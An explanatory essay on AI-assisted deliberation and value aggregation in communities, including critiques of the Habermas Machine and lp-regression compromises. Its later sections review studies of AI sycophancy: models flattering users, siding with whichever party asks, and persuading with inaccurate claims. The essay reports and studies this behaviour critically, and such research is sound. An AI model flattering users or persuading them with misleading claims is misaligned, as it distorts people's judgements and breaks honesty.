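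AI could also widen participation. Sharoff describes iDem, a European project that uses language models to simplify official texts for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. The project judged that between 92% and 96% of the sentences in the European Parliament and United Nations documents it assessed needed simplifying. People who cannot follow the briefing have little chance of an equal say, and a plainer version might help them more than a better group statement would.

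### Objections to consensus as a goal

Habermas told the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the researchers behind the Habermas Machine had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for promotion, according to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025). The researchers had written that, in his view, agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions.

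Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, explains the misreading. Habermas holds that people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to impose their position, but they need not reach it. In a 2022 article, he called consensus "unattainable". The philosopher Alessandro Volpe (2025) makes a related criticism in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*. He thinks AI can benefit deliberation but worries about what kind of agreement a consensus generator would produce and whose moral views it would include. In Zaghouani's summary, a system that optimises for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in working out their views together.

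A system that searches for the statement most people will endorse may favor vague ones. Every member of the mutual-help community could approve of "we value fairness and want everyone to feel supported" without getting any closer to knowing what fairness requires of them. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues accept that larger groups might end up with short, bland statements, although they found the statements from small groups informative.

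Habermolt offers some evidence of this tension. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement and had AI judges rate how well each statement represented the agents' users and how specific its proposed course of action was. The platform's usual method did best on representation but produced vague statements. Giving a language model a single instruction to be specific produced the most concrete statements, but the judges disagreed about whether these were representative. One judge preferred them to a standard summary in only 26% of the comparisons that counted, and the other in 87%. A conflict between being specific and being representative is plausible, but its size depends heavily on which AI is the judge.

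The most direct reply to the critics is that common ground can include disagreement. In the 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues say that a mediator could produce a statement such as "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which would prepare the group for a vote or a negotiation. Members might also accept an outcome they disagree with as legitimate because the process was fair. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025) first published the essay in August 2025, two months before Palomo Hernández's article, so they were not responding to him, although the essay answers his objection.

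This reply works for what an AI mediator could do. A community could ask for a statement of its disagreements, and its members might rank an honest one above a vague one. It works less well for the system DeepMind tested, which the researchers had trained to win endorsement. They measured success mainly by how strongly people approved of the statements and how far groups converged. If a group had ended the hour as divided as before, but with each side understanding the other, the measure of agreement would have shown no progress.

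### Who chose the rules?

Palomo Hernández also argues that DeepMind's designers built a narrow idea of democracy into the machine and treated that idea as neutral. They judged the machine by efficiency, fairness and scale. To save time, they left out the stages in which people question experts and argue with one another. Participants write and rank alone, and the machine relates their views to one another. He concludes that participants serve the machine by supplying it with opinions, when it should serve them.

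Some of his points are weaker than others. He says the machine treats fairness as maximising the group's total satisfaction, but this describes an earlier version from 2022, which added up how much each person was predicted to agree. The 2024 system combines rankings, so a person gains no extra influence by feeling more strongly. He also says the machine treats its final statement as beyond debate, whereas the 2026 essay describes the statement as a proposal that people can criticise, amend or reject. But choosing a voting rule still involves a judgement about values. A rule that gave more weight to the least satisfied member could have produced a different statement for the mutual-help community, and the community's members should know that someone chose the rule.

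His point about the agenda is harder to dismiss. A language model wrote the questions from examples supplied by the designers, who then removed any questions likely to provoke offensive comments. That was reasonable in an experiment. Palomo Hernández accepts that a group could bring its own questions, but real organisers would still have to decide who may add one. For example, if the only question on the agenda is "how should members earn the right to help?", the group may never discuss whether members should have to earn it.

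In the 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues warn that the second model may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. The simulated election would then get some votes wrong, even though it counts them all equally. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. Experience with Habermolt suggests that many people would not do this unless the system asked them at the right moment.

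These problems become more serious as groups grow, and DeepMind had tested groups of no more than five. For 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues propose 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all the clusters together. Residents could read the statements at every level, which is easier than checking a summary of 1,000 opinions. But if two people at every table share a view, all 100 tables' statements could leave it out, even though 200 residents hold it. Participants could also learn to exaggerate their opinions to pull the statement their way, which few have reason to do when the result has no consequences.

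Who owns the mediator also matters. Palomo Hernández points out that a machine that reduces conflict is good publicity for Google, which has an interest in people worrying less about AI. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) extend the criticism to the European Union's citizens' panels and to the habit of treating political problems as technical ones. A company's interest doesn't make its results wrong, and DeepMind has published the questions and data from its experiments for others to examine. But a public body that relied on a company's mediator would also need the right to inspect it, change the voting rule and stop using it.

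The mutual-help community could address some of these objections with fairly little effort. Its members could choose the question themselves and ask for a draft that states what they disagree about. They could then discuss the draft in person, with both the older members and the volunteers present.

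## What can a group do when its members' value systems still differ?

The mutual-help community may talk for months and still disagree about whether fairness means balanced give and take or evenly shared work. Its members could then have a program compute one compromise, adopt several agreements at once, or negotiate terms that everyone can accept, which requires them to give one another reasons. A program can also compute the several agreements, and researchers call both kinds of calculation aggregation, the last step of value inference.

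### Computing one compromise

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, proposed a way to combine value systems, and Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, tested it on more data. As in Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' method, one set of numbers records how well each option serves each value and another records how much each value matters. For each set, the program looks for the collective numbers with the smallest distance from everyone's own:

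distance = [sum of *w*ᵢ × |*x*ᵢ − *x*|^*p*]^(1/*p*)

Here *x*ᵢ is one of person *i*'s numbers, *x* is the matching collective number, and *w*ᵢ is the person's influence. The sum covers every person's numbers. Mathematicians call this an ℓp-regression problem.

The result depends on *p*. When *p* = 1, the program minimises the total distance between the compromise and the group's members. If the compromise is a single number and everyone has equal influence, this gives the median. When *p* = 2, the program gives the average. Larger values of *p* give more weight to big disagreements, and when *p* = ∞ the program minimises the largest distance between the compromise and any one person. Lera-Leri and colleagues call *p* = 1 the utilitarian setting and *p* = ∞ the egalitarian setting, because *p* = ∞ favours whoever would otherwise be furthest from the result.

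*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the difference. Four friends, here called Marta, Hugo, Nora and Leo, are deciding whether to travel by private car or share a car with others. On a scale from 1 to 7, Marta rates the private car's safety at 7, Hugo and Nora rate it at 3, and Leo rates it at 1. For this one rating, arithmetic on the paper's figures gives a compromise of 3 when *p* = 1, 3.5 when *p* = 2, and 4 when *p* = ∞. A compromise of 3 matches Hugo's and Nora's ratings but is four points from Marta's. A compromise of 4 matches no one's rating and is three points from both Marta's and Leo's.

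The friends also rated both ways of travelling for power and tradition. If the program applied *p* = ∞ to all these ratings, the private car and car sharing would each score 4 on every value. The compromise would then favour neither, although three of the four friends would choose car sharing based on their own numbers.

Something similar happened with real data when Lera-Leri and colleagues combined the value systems of 795 people from the Dutch energy survey. Liscio and colleagues had used the same survey to study conflicts between choices and reasons. The table shows each value's collective rank, and lower numbers mean more important values.

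| *p* | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

At *p* = ∞, all five values tie, so a municipality could do little with the ranking. This setting reduced the largest gap between the collective ranking and any individual's from three places to two, and the average gap grew by only 8%.

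The program did even worse when it combined people's views about which values each policy serves. At *p* = 1, it rated no value as relevant to any policy, because fewer than half the participants supported any one pairing. The most popular pairing, between leadership and a policy that puts the municipality in charge, had 45.2% support. At *p* = ∞, it rated every value as half relevant to every policy, because at least one person supported each pairing and at least one had not mentioned it. Only the average showed how many people held each view.

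The choice of *p* can also reverse the result. Lera-Leri and colleagues combined data from 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large survey, to see whether Europe as a whole puts religiosity above permissiveness. With countries weighted by population, religiosity scored 0.444 at *p* = 1 and 0.495 at *p* = 2, so permissiveness came first. Religiosity came first at *p* = 3, with a score of 0.521, and reached 0.580 at *p* = ∞. That last figure is halfway between Georgia's 0.94 and the Czech Republic's 0.22. Population makes no difference at *p* = ∞, so these two countries determined the result for all 34.

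### Who should choose *p*, and for what?

Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot how the compromise changes with *p* before choosing its value. In *Finding Our Moral Values*, Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025) give more specific guidance, based on participatory budgets, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. They recommend *p* = 1 when many people take part and represent the population well, and *p* = ∞ for decisions that matter most to a minority, such as replacing stairs with ramps. An intermediate *p* could correct for low turnout among poorer residents. In Paris, for example, only about 6.5% of residents voted in the 2023 budget.

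A high *p* may not help the minorities it is meant to protect, because it favours people whose numbers are unusual, and they may not be the people most affected by the decision. A wheelchair user may have much the same values as her neighbours, while a resident who objects to all public spending may be furthest from the rest. A high *p* would then help the resident who objects but not the wheelchair user. The value of *p* also doesn't identify who is poor. A city that wanted to correct for differences in turnout could do so more directly by giving extra influence, *w*, to groups that voted less.

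Abia Alonso and colleagues also warn against averaging opposed interpretations of a value. Some people think security requires gun control, and others think it requires owning a gun, so an average might match nobody's view. They suggest treating "public security" and "personal security" as separate values that people can rank. The mutual-help community could likewise list balanced give and take and evenly shared work as separate values. Members could then see that they disagree about which matters more, without having to agree on what fairness means.

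The collective numbers may lead to a decision that nobody wants, even if everyone accepts them. Suppose two members consider a proposal to let people give away credit for help they have provided. The figures are invented, and a positive score means a member supports the proposal.

| | Weight of reciprocity | Weight of kindness | Effect on reciprocity | Effect on kindness | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
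| Member who puts reciprocity first | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.08 |
| Member who puts kindness first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.08 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

Both members oppose the proposal, but their average value system strongly supports it. Each thinks the proposal slightly harms the value she cares about most, but averaging the weights and effects separately hides this.

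To avoid such results, Abia Alonso and colleagues propose a principle called minimal decision divergence. The program should choose the collective value system whose decisions are closest to those each person's own value system would produce. For a city budget, it would compare the projects funded under each resident's values with those funded under the collective values. The researchers plan to develop a method for this, but expect that tailoring it to one kind of decision will take more resources to build and run.

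The principle would work well if the two members only needed a decision. It would be less useful for helping them understand each other, because they oppose the proposal for opposite reasons, and a value system that reproduces their shared answer could misdescribe both of them.

### Letting several agreements stand

Liscio and colleagues had pointed out that when people cluster around different views, a single consensus may represent none of them. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues therefore let the population split into groups, each with its own agreement. Each person sets two limits, one for how far she will move on her judgements of the options and one for the weights she gives to the values. The method then works as follows:

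1. It links two people if their judgements and their weights are both close enough to satisfy the stricter person's limits.
2. It moves each person's numbers towards those of the people she is linked to, while also pulling them back towards what she first reported. The pull back weakens over time.
3. It checks all the links again, cutting those between people who are now too far apart and adding new ones between people who have come close enough.
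4. It repeats the last two steps until everyone in each connected group has the same numbers.

People exchange numbers only with those they are linked to, so no central computer has to store everyone's values. This could matter for sensitive subjects such as medical decisions.

Each group ends up with the numbers that give its members the highest total utility. A person's utility for one rating is:

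utility = −[(*x* − *x*ᵢ) ÷ (1 − ωᵢ)]²

Here *x* is the group's rating, *x*ᵢ is her own, and ωᵢ is the weight she gives to the value. The greater that weight, the faster her utility falls as the group's rating moves away from hers, so the more strongly she pulls the result towards her own rating.

Marta gives safety a weight of 0.2, Hugo 0.6, Nora 0.3 and Leo 0.4. Hugo therefore gives the private car's safety rating four times as much weight as Marta does. The table compares the possible results, all calculated from the paper's figures.

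| Method | Safety rating | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 | 3 | The rating in the middle |
| *p* = 2 | 3.5 | Everyone equally, so Marta's high rating raises the result |
| *p* = ∞ | 4 | Whoever is furthest away, here Marta and Leo |
| Highest total utility | about 3.05 | People who care most about safety, especially Hugo |
| Highest total utility without Marta | about 2.50 | Hugo, Nora and Leo, while Marta keeps her own rating |

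If Marta's limits keep her out of the group, her friends' agreement moves half a point further from her view. That does no harm if she can travel separately. But if all four must go together, they will still have no decision, because they will have two agreements instead of one.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on value systems from 876 participants in the Dutch energy survey and from 36 countries in the European Values Study. Nobody had asked the participants how far they would move, so the researchers gave everyone the same limits, based on how far apart people's value systems were.

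| Limit on how far people move | Groups in the Dutch survey | Groups of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Wider than a quarter of the distances between pairs | 45 | 11 |
| Wider than half of them | 8 | 2 |
| Wider than three quarters of them | 3 | 1 |
| The largest distance | 1 | Not tested |

With the strictest limit, the Dutch survey produced one large group and many small ones, often with a single member. The researchers preferred the division into eight groups. One of the six policies, making the municipality a supplier of sustainable energy for the whole country, came first in two of these groups and last in another, a difference that a single compromise would have hidden. But the paper does not give the sizes of the eight groups, which would affect how a council responded to them.

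The countries split into a mainly Western European group that gave more weight to permissiveness and a group of mainly Eastern European countries, plus Italy and Portugal, that gave more weight to religiosity. According to the paper, the more religious group also rated divorce and parenting by same-sex couples more favourably, but this looks like a labelling mistake. In Lera-Leri and colleagues' figures from the same survey, ratings of both are clearly negative in Georgia, where 94% of people consider religion important, and positive in Denmark, where 24% do.

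In the study, people's utilities were much higher when smaller groups made their own agreements than under a single compromise. This is almost bound to happen, because utility measures how close an agreement is to a person's own value system, and a smaller group's agreement can stay closer to those of its members. If each of the 876 people formed a group of one, everyone would have the highest possible utility without having agreed on anything. A fairer test would be to ask participants whether they accepted their group's agreement.

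The printed rule also doesn't guarantee that people stay within their limits, because it compares linked people's current ratings with each other but never with the ratings they first reported. Suppose four people with equal weights rate an option 1, 3, 5 and 7, and each will move at most 2.5 points. The method links neighbours along this chain and could bring all four to 4. The people who started at 1 and 7 would then have moved three points, more than they had agreed to. Designers could prevent this by also checking how far each person has moved from their first rating.

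Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a government could use such groups to offer different policies in different areas. This would suit uHelp's users, because each community can run the app with its own meaning of fairness. They also suggest that the groups could help target marketing or electoral campaigns at people with particular values. Participants who had shared their values to reach an agreement might reasonably object to campaigns that use those values to persuade them.

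### Negotiating with reasons

Negotiators can look for terms that each side has reason to accept. Software can help by tracking which arguments depend on which values. The computer scientists Trevor Bench-Capon and Katie Atkinson work on a formal approach called value-based argumentation, in which each argument promotes a value and each audience ranks the values. An attack on an argument fails if the audience ranks the value that argument promotes above the value promoted by the attacking argument.

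Suppose a member of the mutual-help community argues that the app should refuse requests from people who never offer help, because this promotes reciprocity. Another member, appealing to care, objects that the rule would leave frail older people without support. The objection defeats the proposal for members who rank care above reciprocity, but not for those who rank reciprocity higher. Both sides can reason correctly about the same arguments and reach opposite conclusions, so either would be wrong to accuse the other of bad logic.

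A third argument could still lead them to agree: older members could offer to phone people who live alone, and the app could count this as help. If everyone accepts that this is true and that it would work, it answers the objection whichever value they rank higher, so both sides can accept the proposal without changing their ranking. If some members are too ill even to make phone calls, the objection still applies to them, but the community would know exactly which part of the disagreement remained.

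Lera-Leri and colleagues mention water governance as a field where decisions have to suit people with different value systems. Pigmans and colleagues have written about using value deliberation in this field, where the people affected discuss the values behind their conflicting interests. For example, a water board might have to set the water level in an area of peat. Farmers want it low so that their machines don't sink, and homeowners want it high because dry peat shrinks and damages their houses. If they discuss only the level, any change that helps one side hurts the other. If they discuss why it matters to them, a farmer may explain that he wants to pass the farm on to his daughter, and a homeowner could reply that shrinking peat will eventually make the farm too wet to work. Both may then find that they care about keeping the land usable for the next generation, and consider a high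 level for most of the year with a lower one at harvest.

As in the virtual citizens' assembly, the agreement would not show whether the farmer had revised his values or only learned a fact. It might reflect bargaining power as well as reasons, since a farmer who does not urgently need a deal can hold out for better terms.

Negotiation is also slow, and Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues argue that it often fails when a population is large or its members differ greatly. Abia Alonso and colleagues add that groups who deliberate can fall into groupthink or become more polarised, and that their conclusions may depend on how the discussion goes. A formula always gives the same result for the same inputs, and members don't need to meet to use it.

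### What calculation leaves out

When a program moves Marta's safety rating from 7 to 3, nobody has told her about accidents or asked why she feels safe in her own car. By the definition used here, her values have not changed. The program has only assigned her a number, which she may reject. Liscio and colleagues recognise this problem and want software to explain its results so that people can challenge them. They also want people to reflect and deliberate with others instead of leaving the adjustment to a machine. In their example of an online discussion, participants could even argue for changing the setting from utilitarian to egalitarian.

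People can also gain from misreporting their values in such a calculation. Suppose Marta really rates the private car's safety at 5, which gives a compromise of 3 for all three values of *p*. If she reports 7 instead, the result stays at 3 for *p* = 1 but rises to 3.5 for *p* = 2 and to 4 for *p* = ∞. So the setting that gives unusual views the most weight also gives the people who hold them the most to gain by exaggerating. Liscio and colleagues warn that a single false report can significantly change an egalitarian result, and call for work with economists and social scientists on ways to encourage honest answers.

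Under the method with several agreements, Marta could instead exaggerate how much she cares about safety. If she raised her weight for it from 0.2 to 0.8, the four friends' safety rating would rise from about 3.05 to 5.62. She would have to lower her other weights and so would have less influence over the ratings for power and tradition, but she might not mind if the safety rating was the most likely to decide the matter. Her friends could not tell from the numbers whether she was sincere, but in a conversation they could at least ask her why safety had suddenly become so important.

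People who refuse to compromise can also gain. Two people are linked only if the link falls within the stricter person's limits, so someone with narrow limits joins only those who already think much as she does. A more flexible person can end up in an agreement far from her original views.

The method may also sort people into like-minded groups that stop hearing from anyone else. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues reply that it doesn't force people apart permanently, because they can keep discovering others and forming new links. But in both of their case studies, the populations split under the stricter limits even though everyone could reach everyone else at every step. Once the numbers have settled, two groups will join only if something outside the calculation changes their members' values or makes those members willing to move further.

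Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest combining calculation with discussion. People who deliberate without reaching a consensus may still come to agree on what they disagree about, which makes the later calculation more meaningful. Another possibility is the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymous questionnaires over several rounds and refine their judgements before someone combines them. In a similar procedure, members of the mutual-help community could report their value systems privately, see where the groups lie, read other groups' reasons, and then report again. If the groups remained, members could decide whether they needed one rule for everyone or could accept two.

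## Does AI make people's value judgements better or worse founded?

Any compromise or negotiated agreement depends on the judgements people bring to it. If members of the mutual-help community hold their views about fairness because a chatbot flattered or misled them, even a careful compromise will keep the faults in those views.

A value judgement is well founded to the extent that its holder has good reasons for it. This means that the facts she relies on are true, she has considered what counts against her view, and she would not reverse it merely because someone worded the question differently. AI could help or hinder her in each respect.

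Suppose the lawyer has quarrelled with her brother, who now makes most of the visits to their father. He says she leaves the hard work to him. She thinks this is unfair because she pays for the nurse, and she asks an AI whether she owes him an apology.

### Flattering answers

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. The Decoder gives an example in which someone asked whether it had been all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. The language model GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said the lack of bins was unfortunate.

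Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested models on 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to see how such answers affect readers. In the live experiment, 800 people each described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. For half of them the AI approved of what they had done, and for the other half it disapproved. On seven-point scales, people with the approving AI rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right than the other half did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise,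 improve the situation or change their behaviour.

The other two experiments used written scenarios, and participants wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after reading a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. Approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may explain part of the effect. An approving reply to the lawyer might similarly cover the nurse's fees in detail without mentioning her brother's evenings.

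People trusted a reply less when the researchers told them it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much. They also rated the approving AI's answers higher and said they were more likely to use it again.

These experiments don't show how much of the difference came from flattery. The researchers told the disapproving AI to treat users' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Approval may have made people more certain, disapproval may have made them less certain, or both. The researchers did not include a neutral AI because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing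 a flattering AI with one that presents several perspectives and, in some studies, with one that challenges users.

The live experiment also had no independent verdict on who was right. The researchers asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have done nothing wrong, and the disapproving AI could have persuaded them to apologise needlessly. The experiment shows that an AI's stance can change how people judge their own conduct, but not which group judged it more accurately. The written scenarios provide better evidence of harm, because Reddit users had already found the person in each one to be at fault.

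Researchers disagree about what counts as sycophancy. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a widely used benchmark, counts emotional validation as one sign of it. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this penalises warmth, and that deliberately cold replies can pass the test. The distinction between warmth and sycophancy matters to the lawyer because an AI could acknowledge that she is exhausted and still tell her that her brother has a point.

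### Flattery compared with no advice

The lawyer's alternative to a flattering AI may be to decide alone, and people who decide alone also tend to favour their first idea. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared deciding alone with talking to a chatbot in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. About 1,500 Americans each faced ten of 30 decisions, which ranged from estimating a tax bill to choosing how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once, talked to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

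The researchers measured polarisation as the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Suppose people who lean towards generosity give $2.00 on average and the others give $0.50, a gap of $1.50. If talking to an AI led them to give $1.80 and $0.70 instead, the gap would shrink to $1.10.

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since about 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no conversation. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the gap to widen. On questions with a correct answer, people's accuracy also improved by 0.12 standard deviations. The more flattering chatbot narrowed the gap less, but did not widen it compared with no conversation. Results for moral decisions did not differ significantly from those for other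 decisions.

This is probably because the chatbot gave people useful information along with the flattery. More than a third of the considerations it raised went against their leaning, and some of these may have been new to them.

This is good evidence against the view that every sycophantic AI makes people more extreme. It is less reassuring about the lawyer's quarrel. In the experiment, the chatbot had a complete description of each problem and could point out something the person had missed. The lawyer's AI has only her account, so it can't supply the facts that her brother would mention. She also has more reason to want a particular answer than someone dividing $3 with a stranger.

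Less polarisation doesn't necessarily mean better judgement either. On questions that depend on personal preference, participants became more confident that they had chosen well, but nobody could check whether they had.

Selective agreement can raise confidence even when everything the AI says is true. In a classic psychology task, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover the rule behind them. Someone who guesses "even numbers that go up by two" may propose 8, 10, 12 and become more confident when she learns that it fits. But the actual rule is "any increasing numbers", which she could discover only by trying something like 3, 7, 20. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) had 557 people look for a rule with chatbots that gave different kinds of feedback. Conlon and Schwardmann cite it as evidence that AI may strengthen confirmation bias. Similarly, an AI that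 lists every sacrifice the lawyer has made for her father would be giving her true examples that could never show her to be wrong.

Flattery doesn't always have this effect. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people became slightly more confident after discussing a topic with an AI, but the increase did not differ significantly between the flattering and objective versions. They felt less respected by the objective version. Flattery may matter more when people discuss their own conduct than when they discuss general opinions.

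### Persuasion by volume

An AI may also argue for a position because someone has told it to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people at this task in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or AI persuader. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved people's ratings than the control conversation did.

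| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

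The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the AI had to match human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. But the effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable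 effect on a new decision to donate.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that where prompting and training methods made AI models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. The researchers tested 19 models on 76,977 people and checked more than 466,000 claims. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade, and additional training could increase persuasiveness by up to 51%.

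Adapting the argument to the individual added less than one point. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that other researchers have found larger effects from tailoring messages to people's psychology, so this question isn't settled.

The 2026 experiments cannot distinguish between three explanations for why people changed their minds after hearing 37 claims. Each relevant fact may have strengthened the case a little, or a longer list may have been more likely to include the one fact that mattered to a particular listener. In either case, people were weighing reasons. But they may instead have treated the length of the list as a sign of a strong case, without weighing any of the claims on it.

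They do show that people were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people who heard a larger share of them were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. It can be sensible to believe a false statistic from a source that seems reliable, but a judgement that rests on that statistic is still badly founded.

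True claims can also mislead if an advocate chooses them. If ten facts support the lawyer's side of the quarrel and ten support her brother's, an AI arguing for her could accurately present only her ten and leave her certain that she is right. To judge how strongly those facts support her side, she would need to know that the AI could have presented as many for him. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI persuaded some people to adopt conspiracy theories and others to reject them, so an AI's success in changing someone's mind is no evidence that the change was an improvement.

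These experiments concerned policies and donations more than values. In the 2025 study, presenting a position in terms of the listener's own moral values persuaded people less than just telling the model to be persuasive. Much of the change may therefore have been in people's factual beliefs. A change in factual beliefs can still alter what a value seems to require. For example, if an AI gave the lawyer false figures about how patients fare with paid carers, it could change what she thinks her values require.

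### Advice that changes with the question

An AI may give unreliable moral advice even when it isn't trying to please or persuade. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked an early version of ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. People who read one of these answers before judging a similar dilemma tended to follow it, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most of them believed they would have made the same judgement without reading it.

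*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several later models with people. The models preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did. Most of them also tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, whatever the wording. Such a model might say no both when the lawyer asks "Should I tell my brother about the partnership?" and when she asks "Should I keep the partnership from him?", which would give her opposite advice. The paper traced both biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

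These models date from about 2024, and newer ones may not have the same biases. But in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) found a related inconsistency in a more recent model. They took 1,000 conflicts, each described once by the person whom Reddit users had judged not at fault and once from the point of view of the person at fault. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that his mother went out without making dinner, and the mother describes the same evening. A model that tells both of them they did nothing wrong has probably sided with whoever was asking.

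DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this in 82.3% of the pairs through its API, the interface for programmers, and in 43% through the public app. On the other measures of sycophancy, the apps of the four companies tested were generally worse than the APIs. Most research uses APIs, so it may misjudge the advice that ordinary users get.

The test is limited because it allowed only a one-word verdict, which left no room for "you both have a point", and because the second version of a story may omit details that mattered to the original judgement. Still, the lawyer could try it herself by starting a new conversation and describing the quarrel as her brother would. If the AI then takes his side, its earlier support for her is very weak evidence that she was right.

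### Taking an AI's word for it

Suppose the AI correctly tells the lawyer that she does owe her brother an apology, and she apologises because it told her to. She can't explain what she is sorry for when he asks.

Moral deference is adopting a moral judgement because someone else holds it, without grasping the reasons for it. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who has begun to wonder whether eating meat is wrong. Eleanor asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that it is, and she believes the friend without thinking further. Hills accepts that Eleanor may come to know that eating meat is wrong, but argues that she doesn't understand why. Someone who understands can explain the reasons in her own words and apply them to a new case. Hills thinks this matters because a good person does the right thing for the reasons that make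 it right, and can justify herself to others.

Paulina Sliwa's *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) replies that people rely on one another's moral judgement all the time, and often should. When someone is too close to a conflict to see it clearly, asking for advice can be the most conscientious thing to do. The lawyer is in this position because she would like to believe she has done enough. Sliwa thinks that when deference seems wrong, there is usually another explanation. For example, the question may be so controversial that nobody can tell whom to trust.

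Hills and Sliwa disagree less about the lawyer than it may seem. Someone who suspects she is biased has good reason to take advice seriously, but she would still be better off understanding it. If her brother needs an apology this evening, she can apologise now and work out the reasons later.

Sliwa's defence is harder to apply when the adviser is an AI, because it works best when a person has some way of telling that her adviser's judgement is good. A friend knows her brother, may have given her sound advice before, and will have to face her if the advice goes badly. The AI has heard only her side, might answer differently if she reworded the question, and may be repeating her own view back to her. Experts also dispute whether moral expertise exists, let alone whether a machine could have it.

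People may treat AI as an authority. Galatolo and colleagues cite studies in which people rated language models' moral responses as more thoughtful or trustworthy than human ones. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, flattery had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. Participants often called the flattering AI "fair" or "honest" when it was only repeating their views.

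Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for deference in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. In some conversations, people asked the AI to judge a partner or relative, and it called that person "toxic" or "narcissistic" without asking users what mattered to them. Severe problems were rare, and even the most common kind, distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But rates were higher in conversations about relationships. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe problems were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up.

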